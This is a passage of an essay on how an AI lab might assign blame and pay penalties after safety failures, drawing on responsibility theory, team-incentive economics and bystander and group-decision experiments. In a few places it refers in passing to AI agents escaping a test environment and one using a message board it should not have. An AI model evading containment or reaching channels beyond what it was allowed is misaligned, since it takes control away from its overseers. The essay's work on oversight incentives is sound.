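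People also consider what is normal when they pick out a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that allows for this. In Thompson's example, an oil company executive contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but can still be one of its most important causes because he or she neglected a duty. A committee therefore needs to grade culpability separately, as UK regulators ask banks to do when the banks penalise named individuals.

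A penalty can also be set separately for each person at fault instead of being divided from a fixed total. Compensation is divided because the victim's loss sets the total, but punishment usually isn't. Two people who commit a robbery together do not each get half a sentence. In *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson similarly allows that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault having to match shares of compensation. If the aim is to penalise conduct, a committee could reasonably cut the pay of all four people who let a check lapse by the full amount that each one's conduct deserved. Shapley shares are more useful when the company has already fixed the total, such as when it divides a set cut among several teams.

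### Failures for which no individual is responsible

All of this assumes that at least one person was responsible, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that sometimes only the group was. Suppose a lab's three-person committee will release a model only if its tests are good, its security is sound and its monitoring is ready. Each member believes that a different one of these conditions is unmet. When they vote on the conditions separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the model is released even though all three members think it shouldn't be.

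Pettit concludes that it would be wrong to hold any of the three responsible, since each opposed the result and voted honestly. But the committee considered the question and made a decision as a body, so Pettit would hold the committee responsible. Otherwise people could arrange their decisions so that nobody ever had to answer for them.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions too quick. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act autonomously, their conduct was a cause by the NESS test, and they could have done something reasonable that was less likely to contribute to it. To block the release, each member of the committee could have voted against a condition they believed was met. If that was reasonable, all three members are responsible, but Pettit assumes it was not.

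Pettit's assumption is somewhat reasonable for a safety committee, because a lab does not want its experts to misreport their views on security to win a vote on something else. The lab can avoid the dilemma more simply by adding a final vote on the release itself. All three members would then vote against the release.

Braham and van Hees also describe gaps that arise from justified but false beliefs. The four conscientious teams with mistaken assumptions about one another's systems would be an example. They had earlier argued that such gaps are unlikely in committees, but in *Voids or Fragmentation* Braham and van Hees concede that this argument is not very convincing outside committees. This matters for AI labs, where many of the decisions that lead to a failure never come to a vote.

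The same paper proves that no set of rules for making decisions together can guarantee all three of the following:

- No single person can force every possible outcome.
- Somebody is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- Everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for exactly the same features.

Braham and van Hees illustrate the third condition, which is the least familiar, with an economics department choosing among three job candidates. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The reverse is true for the member who voted for Charlie.

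Braham and van Hees reject giving one person all the power, and they think gaps give people too little reason to prevent the next harm. They therefore accept that different people will answer for different features of an outcome, which seems a fair description of most failures at a lab. It also means that a pay committee has to judge whether, say, leaving a monitor off was worse than restarting a test too soon, and the people it penalises can dispute that judgement. The theorem shows that some combination of choices and beliefs would produce a gap under any rules meeting the other two conditions, but it does not show how often gaps occur.

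Even when several individuals are plainly at fault, their combined responsibility can also seem too small for the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reviews such cases, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and Thompson finds the same shortfall after financial crises and terrorist attacks. One response is to make the organisation pay the rest. But that does not by itself justify cutting everyone's bonus, because a group can be responsible without each member being at fault. In Pettit's example, a collective cut would fall on three people who all opposed the release.

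After a failure, Thompson would instead make named people responsible for the organisation's structure from then on. Investigators would separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works, and the company would appoint overseers to find and correct those faults. At OpenAI, an overseer might have had to settle whether on-call staff could stop a test run. If the same uncertainty then contributed to another failure, the company would know whose job it had been to remove it. Thompson admits that this involves still more people, though with more precisely defined duties. Overseers also need to know the organisation well and be independent of the people they watch, which are hard to combine because much of that knowledge comes from colleagues they have befriended over the years.

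## What does economic theory say about penalising a group or an individual?

Economists who study incentives ask which penalty would make it worthwhile for an engineer who is short of time to run one more check, whereas a committee that divides responsibility looks back at what people did. That penalty may be unfair, and a fair one may have no effect on the engineer's decision.

Much of the theory concerns moral hazard, which arises when people choose how much care to take, others bear part of the harm from carelessness, and those in charge can't observe the choice directly. The models assume that people weigh expected gains against expected losses, so they leave out the pride and conscience that would lead many engineers to run a safety check without any penalty. The models are therefore better at showing whether a penalty makes people more or less careful, and roughly by how much, than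 at predicting how many will be careless.

### Holmström's team problem

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the collective form of the problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Several people make something together. Each chooses how hard to work and bears the burden of that effort alone, but they all share the value of what they produce. The company can measure the total output but can't tell who contributed what.

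Suppose ten people split their output equally, and an extra hour of work costs one of them $50 in effort but adds $100 to the output. The extra hour would make the team as a whole better off, but the person who works it receives only $10 of the $100 and so has no reason to work it. All ten face the same incentive, so the team produces less than its members would like.

Changing the shares doesn't help, as long as the team divides the whole output among its members. Let *x* be the output, *a*ᵢ the effort of person *i*, *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) the cost of that effort and *s*ᵢ(*x*) the person's share. Effort is efficient when the last unit adds as much to the output as it costs:

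∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

But person *i* stops working when

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

Both equations hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1, so each person must receive a full dollar for every extra dollar of output. A team of ten would have to pay out ten dollars for each extra dollar it earned.

This argument covers only smooth sharing rules. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's paper, gives a proof that also covers rules that aren't smooth. Nobody can tell from low output who slacked, so a rule has to deter everyone at once. Near the efficient level of effort, a person whose slacking costs the team $1,000 saves effort worth roughly $1,000. To deter all ten people, the rule must take about $1,000 from each of them when output falls by $1,000. That is $10,000 in total, but the team has only $1,000 less to share, so the other $9,000 has to leave the team.

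Holmström's remedy is to let money leave the group when output falls short. Each member receives a fixed sum if the output reaches a target and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose full effort costs each of the ten people $50,000 and produces $1 million in total, and the company pays each of them $90,000 for meeting the target. Anyone who slacks saves at most $50,000 and loses $90,000. The penalty works because one person's slacking is enough to cost all ten their pay.

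### What a group penalty needs in order to work

Somebody outside the team has to keep the forfeited money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that once output has fallen short, all the members would rather cancel the agreement and share the output that remains. An outsider who is due to receive the money will enforce the agreement, but also gains when the team fails. That gain is a small worry at an AI lab, where a serious failure would normally cost shareholders far more than they saved on bonuses. A more realistic danger is that the company calls a borderline incident serious to save money.

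A company could remove that temptation by fixing its total pay budget in advance. *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets* (Ishiguro and Yasuda, 2018) links this arrangement to cases where employers have to judge performance subjectively. But the company must then pay out the whole budget whatever happens, so it can move money from a careless employee to the others but can't cut everyone's pay.

The basic model also leaves out luck. Output depends only on effort, so a team that works properly never pays the penalty. But a lab can take every reasonable precaution and still have a safety failure, and a collective pay cut then penalises people who were all careful. To deter slacking, the penalty must also be larger than what each person gains by it, yet it can't exceed what the company is able to withhold or recover.

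Even without bad luck, an all-or-nothing penalty can fail to motivate a team, because someone who expects a colleague to slack expects to lose the money anyway and so has no reason to make an effort. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of the theory, compares this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too. Staff who are convinced that another team always cuts corners may respond to the threat of a collective pay cut by no longer taking care themselves.

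The effect of a collective penalty also depends on how people's work fits together. Rauh (2017) finds that penalising the whole team causes no free riding (relying on others' efforts while saving one's own) if one person's slacking is certain to spoil the output. Keeping AI agents inside a test environment is a little like this, because one open port can be enough to let them out. Successive checks are the opposite case, because a researcher's own check matters only when the evaluators miss a dangerous behaviour, and they may be likely to catch it. Labs deliberately add layers of checks, and each new layer reduces what any one person gains from being careful under a collective pay cut.

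Rasmusen also describes how a team can do without an outsider by punishing its members at random, if they dislike risk enough. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one member pays and the rest benefit. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one member, who receives the entire output. The massacre contract works in a wider range of conditions because it exposes members to more risk. Punishing innocent people does no damage in this model because the threat keeps everyone working, so nobody ever carries it out. When failures can also happen by bad luck, a company does carry out its threats, and it matters a great deal whom it punishes.

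### An engineer deciding whether to run a check

Suppose an engineer could run one more check before a release. The check would cost the engineer $2,000, mostly in time taken from other work, and would lower the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 8%.

Suppose the lab cuts everyone's bonus by $20,000 after a failure. The check reduces the engineer's expected loss by 0.02 × $20,000 = $400, much less than the check's $2,000 cost, so the engineer skips it. If 400 people face the same cut, the check would reduce their combined expected loss by $160,000, but the engineer would bear the whole cost and receive only a four-hundredth of the benefit.

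Suppose the lab instead takes $60,000 from anyone it finds to have been careless, and that after a failure it has a 50% chance of detecting a skipped check. Skipping the check then carries an expected penalty of 0.10 × 0.5 × $60,000 = $3,000. That would be enough to make running the check worthwhile if investigators never blamed careful people. But if they wrongly blame a careful engineer in a fraction *e* of failures, running the check still carries an expected penalty of 0.08 × *e* × $60,000. At an error rate of 10%, that penalty is $480, so running the check saves the engineer $2,520, which is still enough. At 30%, the penalty rises to $1,440 and the saving falls to $1,560, which is too little. The break-even error rate is about 21%.

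| Penalty after a failure | Expected loss if the engineer skips the check | Expected loss if the engineer runs it | Gain from running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 from everyone | $2,000 | $1,600 | $400 |
| $60,000 from everyone | $6,000 | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| $60,000 from people found careless, no wrongful blame | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| The same, with 10% wrongful blame | $3,000 | $480 | $2,520 |
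| The same, with 30% wrongful blame | $3,000 | $1,440 | $1,560 |

In general, let *p*₀ be the chance of failure without the check and *p*₁ the chance with it. Let *d* be the chance that investigators detect carelessness after a failure, *F* the penalty and *c* the cost of the check. The engineer runs the check if

(*p*₀*d* − *p*₁*e*) × *F* > *c*.

A collective cut is the special case in which *d* and *e* both equal 1, because it penalises careless and careful people alike. With these numbers, a penalty on individuals motivates the engineer more per dollar than a collective cut until the error rate reaches 37.5%. A committee therefore doesn't need to be very accurate to do better than one that doesn't try to find out who was careless, but it must be more accurate than that to make this particular check worth running at $60,000.

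A collective cut would have to exceed $100,000 per person to have the same effect, which is more than the $70,000 bonus assumed earlier for an OpenAI employee. Owning shares may already give staff a stronger incentive. An Anthropic employee who would lose $180,000 if a failure took 1% off the share price gains an expected $3,600 from doing the check, without any penalty.

Collective cuts also cost careful people money. Even if the engineer runs the check, each of the 400 colleagues faces an 8% chance of losing $20,000, an expected loss of $640,000 across the group. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), who analyse collective punishment in law, argue that enforcers tend to discount or ignore this cost to the group's members. A company can't ignore it for long, because staff who expect to lose pay through no fault of their own will either want higher pay or leave.

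### Evidence about the person's own conduct

A lab can lower its error rate by choosing better evidence. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains the informativeness principle, which says that an additional piece of evidence improves a pay scheme if and only if it adds information about what the person did. His example is burglary insurance. A break-in is some evidence of how careful the owner was, but the value of the stolen goods adds no more. The insurer should therefore make the owner pay a fixed amount towards any claim.

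By the same reasoning, if an engineer's care affects whether AI agents escape but not what they do afterwards, the penalty should not rise with the damage. The UK approach, which allows heavier penalties when the impact is greater, is hard to reconcile with this. One could defend it by arguing that people should take more care when a failure could do more damage, but that would justify basing the penalty on foreseeable damage, whether or not it occurred.

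If the lab can tell for certain from a log whether the engineer ran the check, a later failure adds no evidence about that decision. The lab could audit 5% of checks at random and take $60,000 from anyone found to have skipped one. The expected penalty for skipping would again be $3,000, but the lab wouldn't have to wait for a failure, and staff who ran their checks wouldn't be penalised. This works only for care that leaves a record.

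### Colleagues who know more than managers

The engineer example assumes that nobody else can influence the decision. In practice, close colleagues may know that the engineer is about to skip the check when managers and investigators don't. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson used this point to defend group penalties in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). Members of a group may not be to blame for what one of them does, but they are often well placed to identify and control that person, and penalising them all gives them a reason to do so.

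Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, studied the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which relied on peer pressure to get loans repaid. The bank lent about $70 on average to people who formed groups of about five. If one member fell behind on repayments, the whole group risked losing access to credit. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders in the country recovered 30% to 40%. Peer pressure doesn't explain all of the difference, because members also helped one another through bad months and chose their own partners, whereas staff at a lab rarely choose who shares their bonus pool.

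Varian also compares monitors who lower the cost of the right action with monitors who raise the cost of the wrong one. The employer gains more from a dollar's reduction than from a dollar's increase. Both make the right action relatively more attractive, but the reduction also makes the job more attractive, so the employer can pay less to fill it. A colleague who reduced the cost of the engineer's check to $300 by automating most of it would make it worth running even under the $20,000 collective cut. To have the same effect through threats, that colleague would have to make skipping the check $1,600 more costly.

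Colleagues have a reason to go to that trouble if the group is large enough. Each of them gains an expected $400 if the engineer runs the check, which costs $2,000. Five people, including the engineer, would break even, while six would gain $2,400 between them. So a group of six or more would benefit from an understanding that everyone runs their checks, as long as they can hold one another to it.

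Working together repeatedly makes such an understanding possible. Suppose six engineers each have a similar check to run every month on different systems, and each failure costs each of them $20,000. If they all run their checks, each engineer spends $2,000 and gains $400 from each of the six checks, which leaves $400 a month. An engineer who skips a check is $1,600 better off that month. But if the others respond by giving up their own checks, the engineer loses the $400 a month from cooperating. The engineer therefore has nothing to gain by skipping if they can expect at least four more months of cooperation. If δ is the chance each month that the group will still be together the next month, the expected number of future months is δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 80%.

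Che and Yoo's *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (2001) analyses long-term teamwork more generally and shows that it can make modest group incentives the best scheme. Arya, Fellingham and Glover's *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* gives an example in which an employer should tie each manager's pay to both managers' results, even though it can measure each manager's separately. Tying their pay together gives the managers a reason to watch each other and a way to punish each other.

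The usual punishment in these models is to stop making an effort, which suits safety work poorly because a team that responded to one skipped check by skipping more would be dangerous. Real colleagues have milder options, such as complaining, refusing to help with something else, or speaking to the manager. The case for peer monitoring at a lab depends on whether these are strong enough to deter skipped checks.

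It also depends on the group being small and stable. An 80% chance of staying together until the next check is easy to reach if checks are monthly but hard if they are yearly, particularly in an industry where rivals compete so hard for staff. Fleckinger and colleagues cite MacLeod's earlier argument that mobile workers weaken collective schemes because they have less time to learn what to expect from one another. More members would increase the joint gain, but in a group of 400 hardly anyone would notice a skipped check. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output, and that data from a large US population survey fit this prediction. A collective cut therefore has a better chance of working with a team of eight than with a whole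 company.

### When the group hides the failure

After something has gone wrong, the same colleagues may instead use what they know to conceal it. Suppose the six engineers discover a failure that nobody else has noticed. If they report it, each loses $20,000. If they stay quiet, it has a 25% chance of coming to light. To remove the incentive to stay quiet, the lab would have to threaten each of them with a further $60,000 penalty for concealment, since 0.25 × ($20,000 + $60,000) = $20,000.

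If only the careless person is penalised, that person is still tempted to hide the failure, but the other five lose nothing by reporting it. A collective cut gives every witness a financial reason to stay silent, and anyone who reports the failure also costs each of their closest colleagues $20,000. The lab could waive the cut for failures that a team reports promptly, but the cut would then be less effective at preventing them.

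In principle, an employer can pay people to report on one another. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a scheme in which each of two workers says whether the other made an effort. A worker who says the other slacked earns a bonus, but pays a larger fine if the other's project then succeeds. If the bonus and fine are set correctly, both work hard and report honestly, and the employer gets the best possible result at no extra cost. But both workers would be better off if they slacked and vouched for each other. The survey mentions this risk of collusion as a possible reason firms are reluctant to base pay on colleagues' evaluations.

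Peer monitoring is most likely to work in small, stable groups, but concealment is also easiest there, because people who have known each other for a long time are better at keeping secrets as well as enforcing good habits. The effect of a collective penalty therefore depends heavily on whether the failure would come out anyway. A break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, is likely to surface, but an odd result in a training log, or an AI agent using a message board it shouldn't have, may never reach anyone outside the team. A collective pay cut gives people the most reason to hide these early signs.

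Colleagues can also undo a penalty on an individual by sharing it. If the six engineers agree to split any $60,000 penalty equally, the one deciding whether to run the check bears only $10,000. Even with no wrongful blame, the gain from running the check falls from $3,000 to $500, so the engineer skips it. Varian shows that an employer is always worse off when workers insure one another against the same outcomes that determine their pay. A manager who quietly makes up for a penalty with a larger bonus the next year also undoes it.

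### Measured and unmeasured work

So far the engineer has had one decision to make, but most jobs consist of many tasks, and investigators can document only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited attention between tasks. If the employer rewards a task that is easy to measure, the worker shifts attention to it from tasks that are hard to measure. In their main example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

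In their model, it can be best to offer no incentive pay at all. They consider a builder who divides time between finishing promptly, which the customer can measure, and good workmanship, which the customer values but can't measure. Any bonus for promptness leads the builder to focus entirely on finishing promptly. With a fixed price, the builder is willing to divide the time as the customer asks. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, which seems reasonable for most research staff.

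Penalising named individuals encourages staff to focus on work that investigators can check. Investigators can see from a log that someone skipped a test, but not that a researcher failed to pursue a vague suspicion. If the lab penalises only skipped tests, staff will probably run and carefully record every required test, and spend less time on suspicions. The expert testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off were doing this kind of unmeasured work. It is equally hard to credit anyone for helping another team. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that strong incentives on individual projects are dangerous when people also do joint work that is hard to measure.

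An employer has two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. It can pay for the work using whatever poor measure exists, or reduce the rewards for the tasks that compete with it. Holmström's lecture applies this to BP, whose exploration arm was under pressure to be more aggressive before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Successful exploration was easy to measure, while a slightly late repair to a backup system seemed to carry little risk. The pressure for results was probably one of several causes of the disaster.

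Reducing competing rewards could be cheaper for a lab than any pay penalty. Suppose $1,700 of the check's $2,000 cost to the engineer is the expected loss of a bonus for releasing on time. If the lab drops that bonus, the cost falls to $300, and the $400 gain from a modest collective cut is enough to make the check worthwhile. A lab that adds a safety penalty but keeps a large bonus for meeting release dates weakens the penalty's effect.

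Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. An AI lab would therefore keep safety evaluators off the bonuses that product teams earn for launches. The model also implies that only one person should be responsible for each task. The mathematics covers only two workers and relies on some simplifying assumptions, but the conclusion supports writing down who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. A lab can still have overlapping safeguards, as long as it gives two people separate checks instead of making them jointly responsible for one.

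## What have experiments found about people who share responsibility?

Two people with separate checks to run may still rely on each other. Psychologists and economists have measured how much people do this by varying a group's size, or its rules for sharing money and blame, and recording what the members do.

### Reporting an emergency alone or among others

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 students in New York, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with other participants, who were actually recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else was helping.

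Of the 13 students who believed that nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% went to report it before the voice cut out after about two minutes. Among the 26 who believed that one other person could hear, 62% did so, as did 31% of the 13 who believed that four others could. All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported it, compared with only 62% of those who thought four others were listening.

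Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help. Students who believed others were listening said this had not affected them, but the results show that it had. If an engineer denies having assumed that somebody else would deal with an alert, an investigator therefore can't put much weight on the answer, even if it is honest.

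If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for a lone listener. The main harm was delay. Darley and Latané calculate that 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50% chance of having received help from a lone listener and no chance of having received it from a group of five. Delay can matter a great deal at an AI lab too, since the intrusion into Hugging Face began only four days after OpenAI resumed its tests.

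The effect also depends on the kind of emergency. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011) and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger makes it obvious that someone needs help. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

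Early warnings at an AI lab probably resemble the intercom experiment more than a street fight. An agent leaving notes on a message board is not obviously an emergency, and the person who notices it usually can't see whether a colleague has already reported it. A lab could easily reduce that uncertainty by showing everyone who receives an alert whether anyone has taken charge of it.

### Effort that nobody can trace

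People also tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies of the effect in *Social Loafing* (1993). They found it in many kinds of task, but it shrank or disappeared when someone could evaluate each person's contribution, and it was weaker when people found the task meaningful. People were also more likely to ease off when they expected their co-workers to do well. At a lab, researchers might therefore check their own models less carefully because the evaluators are good at their jobs. Recording who ran which check could counteract this even if no penalty followed.

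Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested Holmström's team problem with real money in experiments on 408 students. Most of the students played in anonymous groups of six for 25 rounds at a time. In each round, everyone privately chose an effort between 0 and 100, and higher efforts cost more. Under the simplest scheme, the group then shared its revenue equally. The group would have earned the most if everyone had chosen 75, but a member who cared only about money did best by choosing 12.5. The average choice fell from 34.86 in the first round to 18.63 in the last, so most of the effort above the selfish level disappeared within about an hour.

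Not every experiment finds free riding. *Can Group-Incentives Without Participation Survive the Free-Rider Problem?* compares two group pay schemes with a flat wage. Both schemes led to lasting improvements in performance, and there was no evidence that people relied on their co-workers' efforts. This may be because people calculate less when they do a real and tiresome task, as these participants did, than when they choose a number from a table of costs, as Nalbantian and Schotter's students did. Nalbantian and Schotter note that most studies of real companies find that group incentives raise productivity, but they consider many of those studies weak because companies that adopt such schemes may differ from others in other ways.

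### Harmful choices in groups

Some safety decisions resemble moral choices, such as whether to approve a release that benefits the company but puts outsiders at risk. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let students choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. About a quarter of those who decided alone took the $6. In another version, two students chose at the same time, and the unfair division went ahead only if both chose it. About two-thirds of the students did. Either student could have guaranteed the stranger $5, but each could also hope that the other would choose the fair division.

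Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the opposite rule, under which one bad choice is enough to cause the harm. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the gassing of a healthy laboratory mouse, after showing them a video of the procedure. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which would die if any member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% took it. Every group had at least one such member, so all the mice died. (The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would normally have killed anyway, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

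That difference could plausibly have been due to chance, but a second experiment found a larger one. People could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. The share was 58.3% in groups of eight, where one member keeping the money was enough to cancel the group's €120 donation. When the groups repeated the choice after learning what had happened, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

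People who thought it unlikely that the other seven would all refuse the money were much more likely to take it themselves. Most people greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, which was about 0.2% in the first round of the charity experiment. Accurate beliefs would probably have led to more selfish choices. A manager who warns staff that "everyone cuts corners" might therefore make them less careful. But some people did not base their choice on whether it would affect the outcome, since about 18% of those who were certain that it would make no difference still refused the money.

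Falk and colleagues also had the members of 30 groups decide about the donation one after another, knowing what earlier members had chosen. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of later members took the €10, compared with about a third when it could still be saved. Later reviewers in a series of sign-offs might likewise object less often if they believe executives have already settled on a release than if they think the decision is still open, because they would have less reason to object.

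The division between two students resembles successive safety checks, and the mouse experiment resembles keeping agents inside a test environment. Responsibility becomes diffuse in both. People doing successive checks hope that a colleague will do the right thing, while people containing agents expect that a colleague will do the wrong thing, so their own care seems pointless.

### Passing the decision to someone else

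Managers can also share responsibility by delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, ran experiments in which 920 students, in groups of four, divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40 in most versions. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give the second player 9 and leave 1 each for the other two. In some versions, the first player could instead pass the decision to the second, who could not refuse it. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

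| How the unfair division came about | Average deduction, first player | Average deduction, second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the first player could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| First player left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A first player who delegated avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair division, even though both players gained equally from it. The students evidently expected this, since 56% of first players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, while the punishers never learned to penalise it more heavily.

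Delegation did not make unfair divisions more common. When punishment was possible, the division was fair 61% of the time with delegation and 63% without. But far fewer first players chose the fair division themselves when they could delegate, and when delegation led to an unfair division, the second player received most of the punishment.

The third row of the table is the most worrying for a company. Here the first player could get the unfair division only by delegating, so the purpose of delegating was easier to guess. Punishers still took only slightly more from the first player than before, and the difference was not statistically significant. An executive who leaves a release decision to an engineer with a large bonus for meeting the deadline is in much the same position as that first player. Keeping senior managers responsible for work they delegate would counteract this leniency,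 but a pay committee might have to go against its members' instincts to do so. The comparison is imperfect because the punishers in the experiment were victims who had lost money, while a committee should be more detached.

### Penalties for groups and for individuals

Nalbantian and Schotter also tested a group penalty of the kind Holmström proposed. Members shared the group's revenue only if its output reached 450, which is what six people choosing an effort of 75 would produce. Otherwise each received about 1 point. But output also included a random number between −40 and 40, so a group whose members all chose 75 would still miss the target about half the time. After points were deducted for effort, each member of such a group could expect only 3.5 points per round, compared with about 17 if everyone had behaved selfishly under equal sharing. Someone who made no effort was certain to get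 about 1 point, so a penalty severe enough to make full effort worthwhile left diligent people with almost nothing to gain from that effort.

Average output was higher when teams competed than under any of the schemes with a fixed target. The losing team had to give the winning team 360 points, or 60 per member. Groups that had fallen into low effort during 25 rounds of equal sharing put less effort into the next scheme than groups that started with it. If the same is true of companies, a lab would do better to introduce a collective penalty when it forms a team than after standards have slipped.

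The effect of individual penalties depended heavily on the chance of detection. Thirty of the students worked under a scheme that paid 112.5 points a round, or only 18.75 if the experimenters caught them making less than the required effort of 75. That effort cost them 56.25 points. With a 70% chance of detection, a student who made no effort faced an expected loss of about 66 points, which was more than the cost of the effort. With a 30% chance, the expected loss was only about 28. Nalbantian and Schotter conclude that monitoring can produce high effort but is likely to fail unless detection is very probable. In principle, a heavier penalty could make up for a low chance of detection, but at 30% it would have to exceed 187 points, more than the students were paid for the round.

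A Bank of England study, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018), tested malus by having 173 people, many of them students, choose investments for an imaginary bank. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three bonus schemes. The first paid in proportion to the investment's return, the second did the same up to a cap, and the third imitated malus by paying only if the investment also avoided a loss in the following period. People in the capped and malus groups were less likely to choose the riskiest investments than those with the simple proportional bonus.

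The advantage disappeared when the bonus also depended on reaching a high target. All three groups then took much more risk, and Harris and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. A target changes the choice because a safe investment that is bound to fall short earns no bonus, so there is nothing for malus to reduce. In the model of Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2026), a worker who faces a bonus threshold chooses how hard to work and how much of that effort to put into a risky method. An AI lab that added malus to a large bonus for beating a rival's benchmark score might see a similar result.

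Malus did not seem to discourage effort. Participants could do tedious sums to find better investments. Harris and colleagues report that 6.8% of the malus group attempted none, compared with 8.8% of those with a proportional bonus and 19.3% of those with a cap. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the apparent effect of the cap is based on eleven people attempting no sums, compared with five in the proportional bonus group.

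In this experiment, people lost a bonus only because of their own choices. A follow-up by Harris, Tanaka and Soane with 253 participants tested something closer to a collective penalty. People took more risk when their bonus depended on how they performed relative to their peers, and malus reduced their risk-taking much less in those conditions. But they took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss. This is some of the most direct evidence for a collective penalty, since it concerns risk and not just effort. The results also suggest that the competition that raised output in Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment would be a dangerous way to motivate people whose work involves serious risks.

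### Judging the decision or the result

A duty to take reasonable steps requires a committee to judge a manager's conduct, not its outcome. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment shows how hard people find this. The first player could leave the decision to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. Punishers took 2.98 points from a player who did this if the result was unfair, but only 0.56 if it was fair, although the player had taken the same risk in both cases. They set these deductions in advance for every possible result, so anger at the actual result can't explain the difference. A company that writes its penalty scale before anything goes wrong might still introduce the same bias.

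Having to justify a decision can make people think harder about it, but only under some conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the evidence in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people were most careful and self-critical when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to agree with it, and people who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done. A safety evaluator who reports to an executive with a fixed release date knows which conclusion the executive would prefer, and so may be inclined to agree.

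A later experiment found more benefit in judging people by results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that others could use.

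Forecasters regularly learn whether they were right, but a lab might go years between serious failures. A manager with poor controls could have a clean record for most of that time, and one with good controls could have a failure through bad luck. Results are therefore a much weaker guide to the quality of a safety manager's work than to a forecaster's, which strengthens the case for judging managers on the steps they took. Sharing knowledge also matters more at a lab, because in both of OpenAI's failures the relevant facts were spread among several people.

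### From students to expert teams

Most of these experiments involved students and small sums. Nalbantian and Schotter's students earned about $14 to $15 for 80 minutes, and participants in the first Bank of England study received about £19 on average, including a £10 fee. Someone might be careless with €10 but not with $60,000. However, the size of a penalty also has to be compared with the person's wealth. For an Anthropic employee with $18 million in shares, a $20,000 cut is about 0.1% of that, and might matter no more than €10 does to a student.

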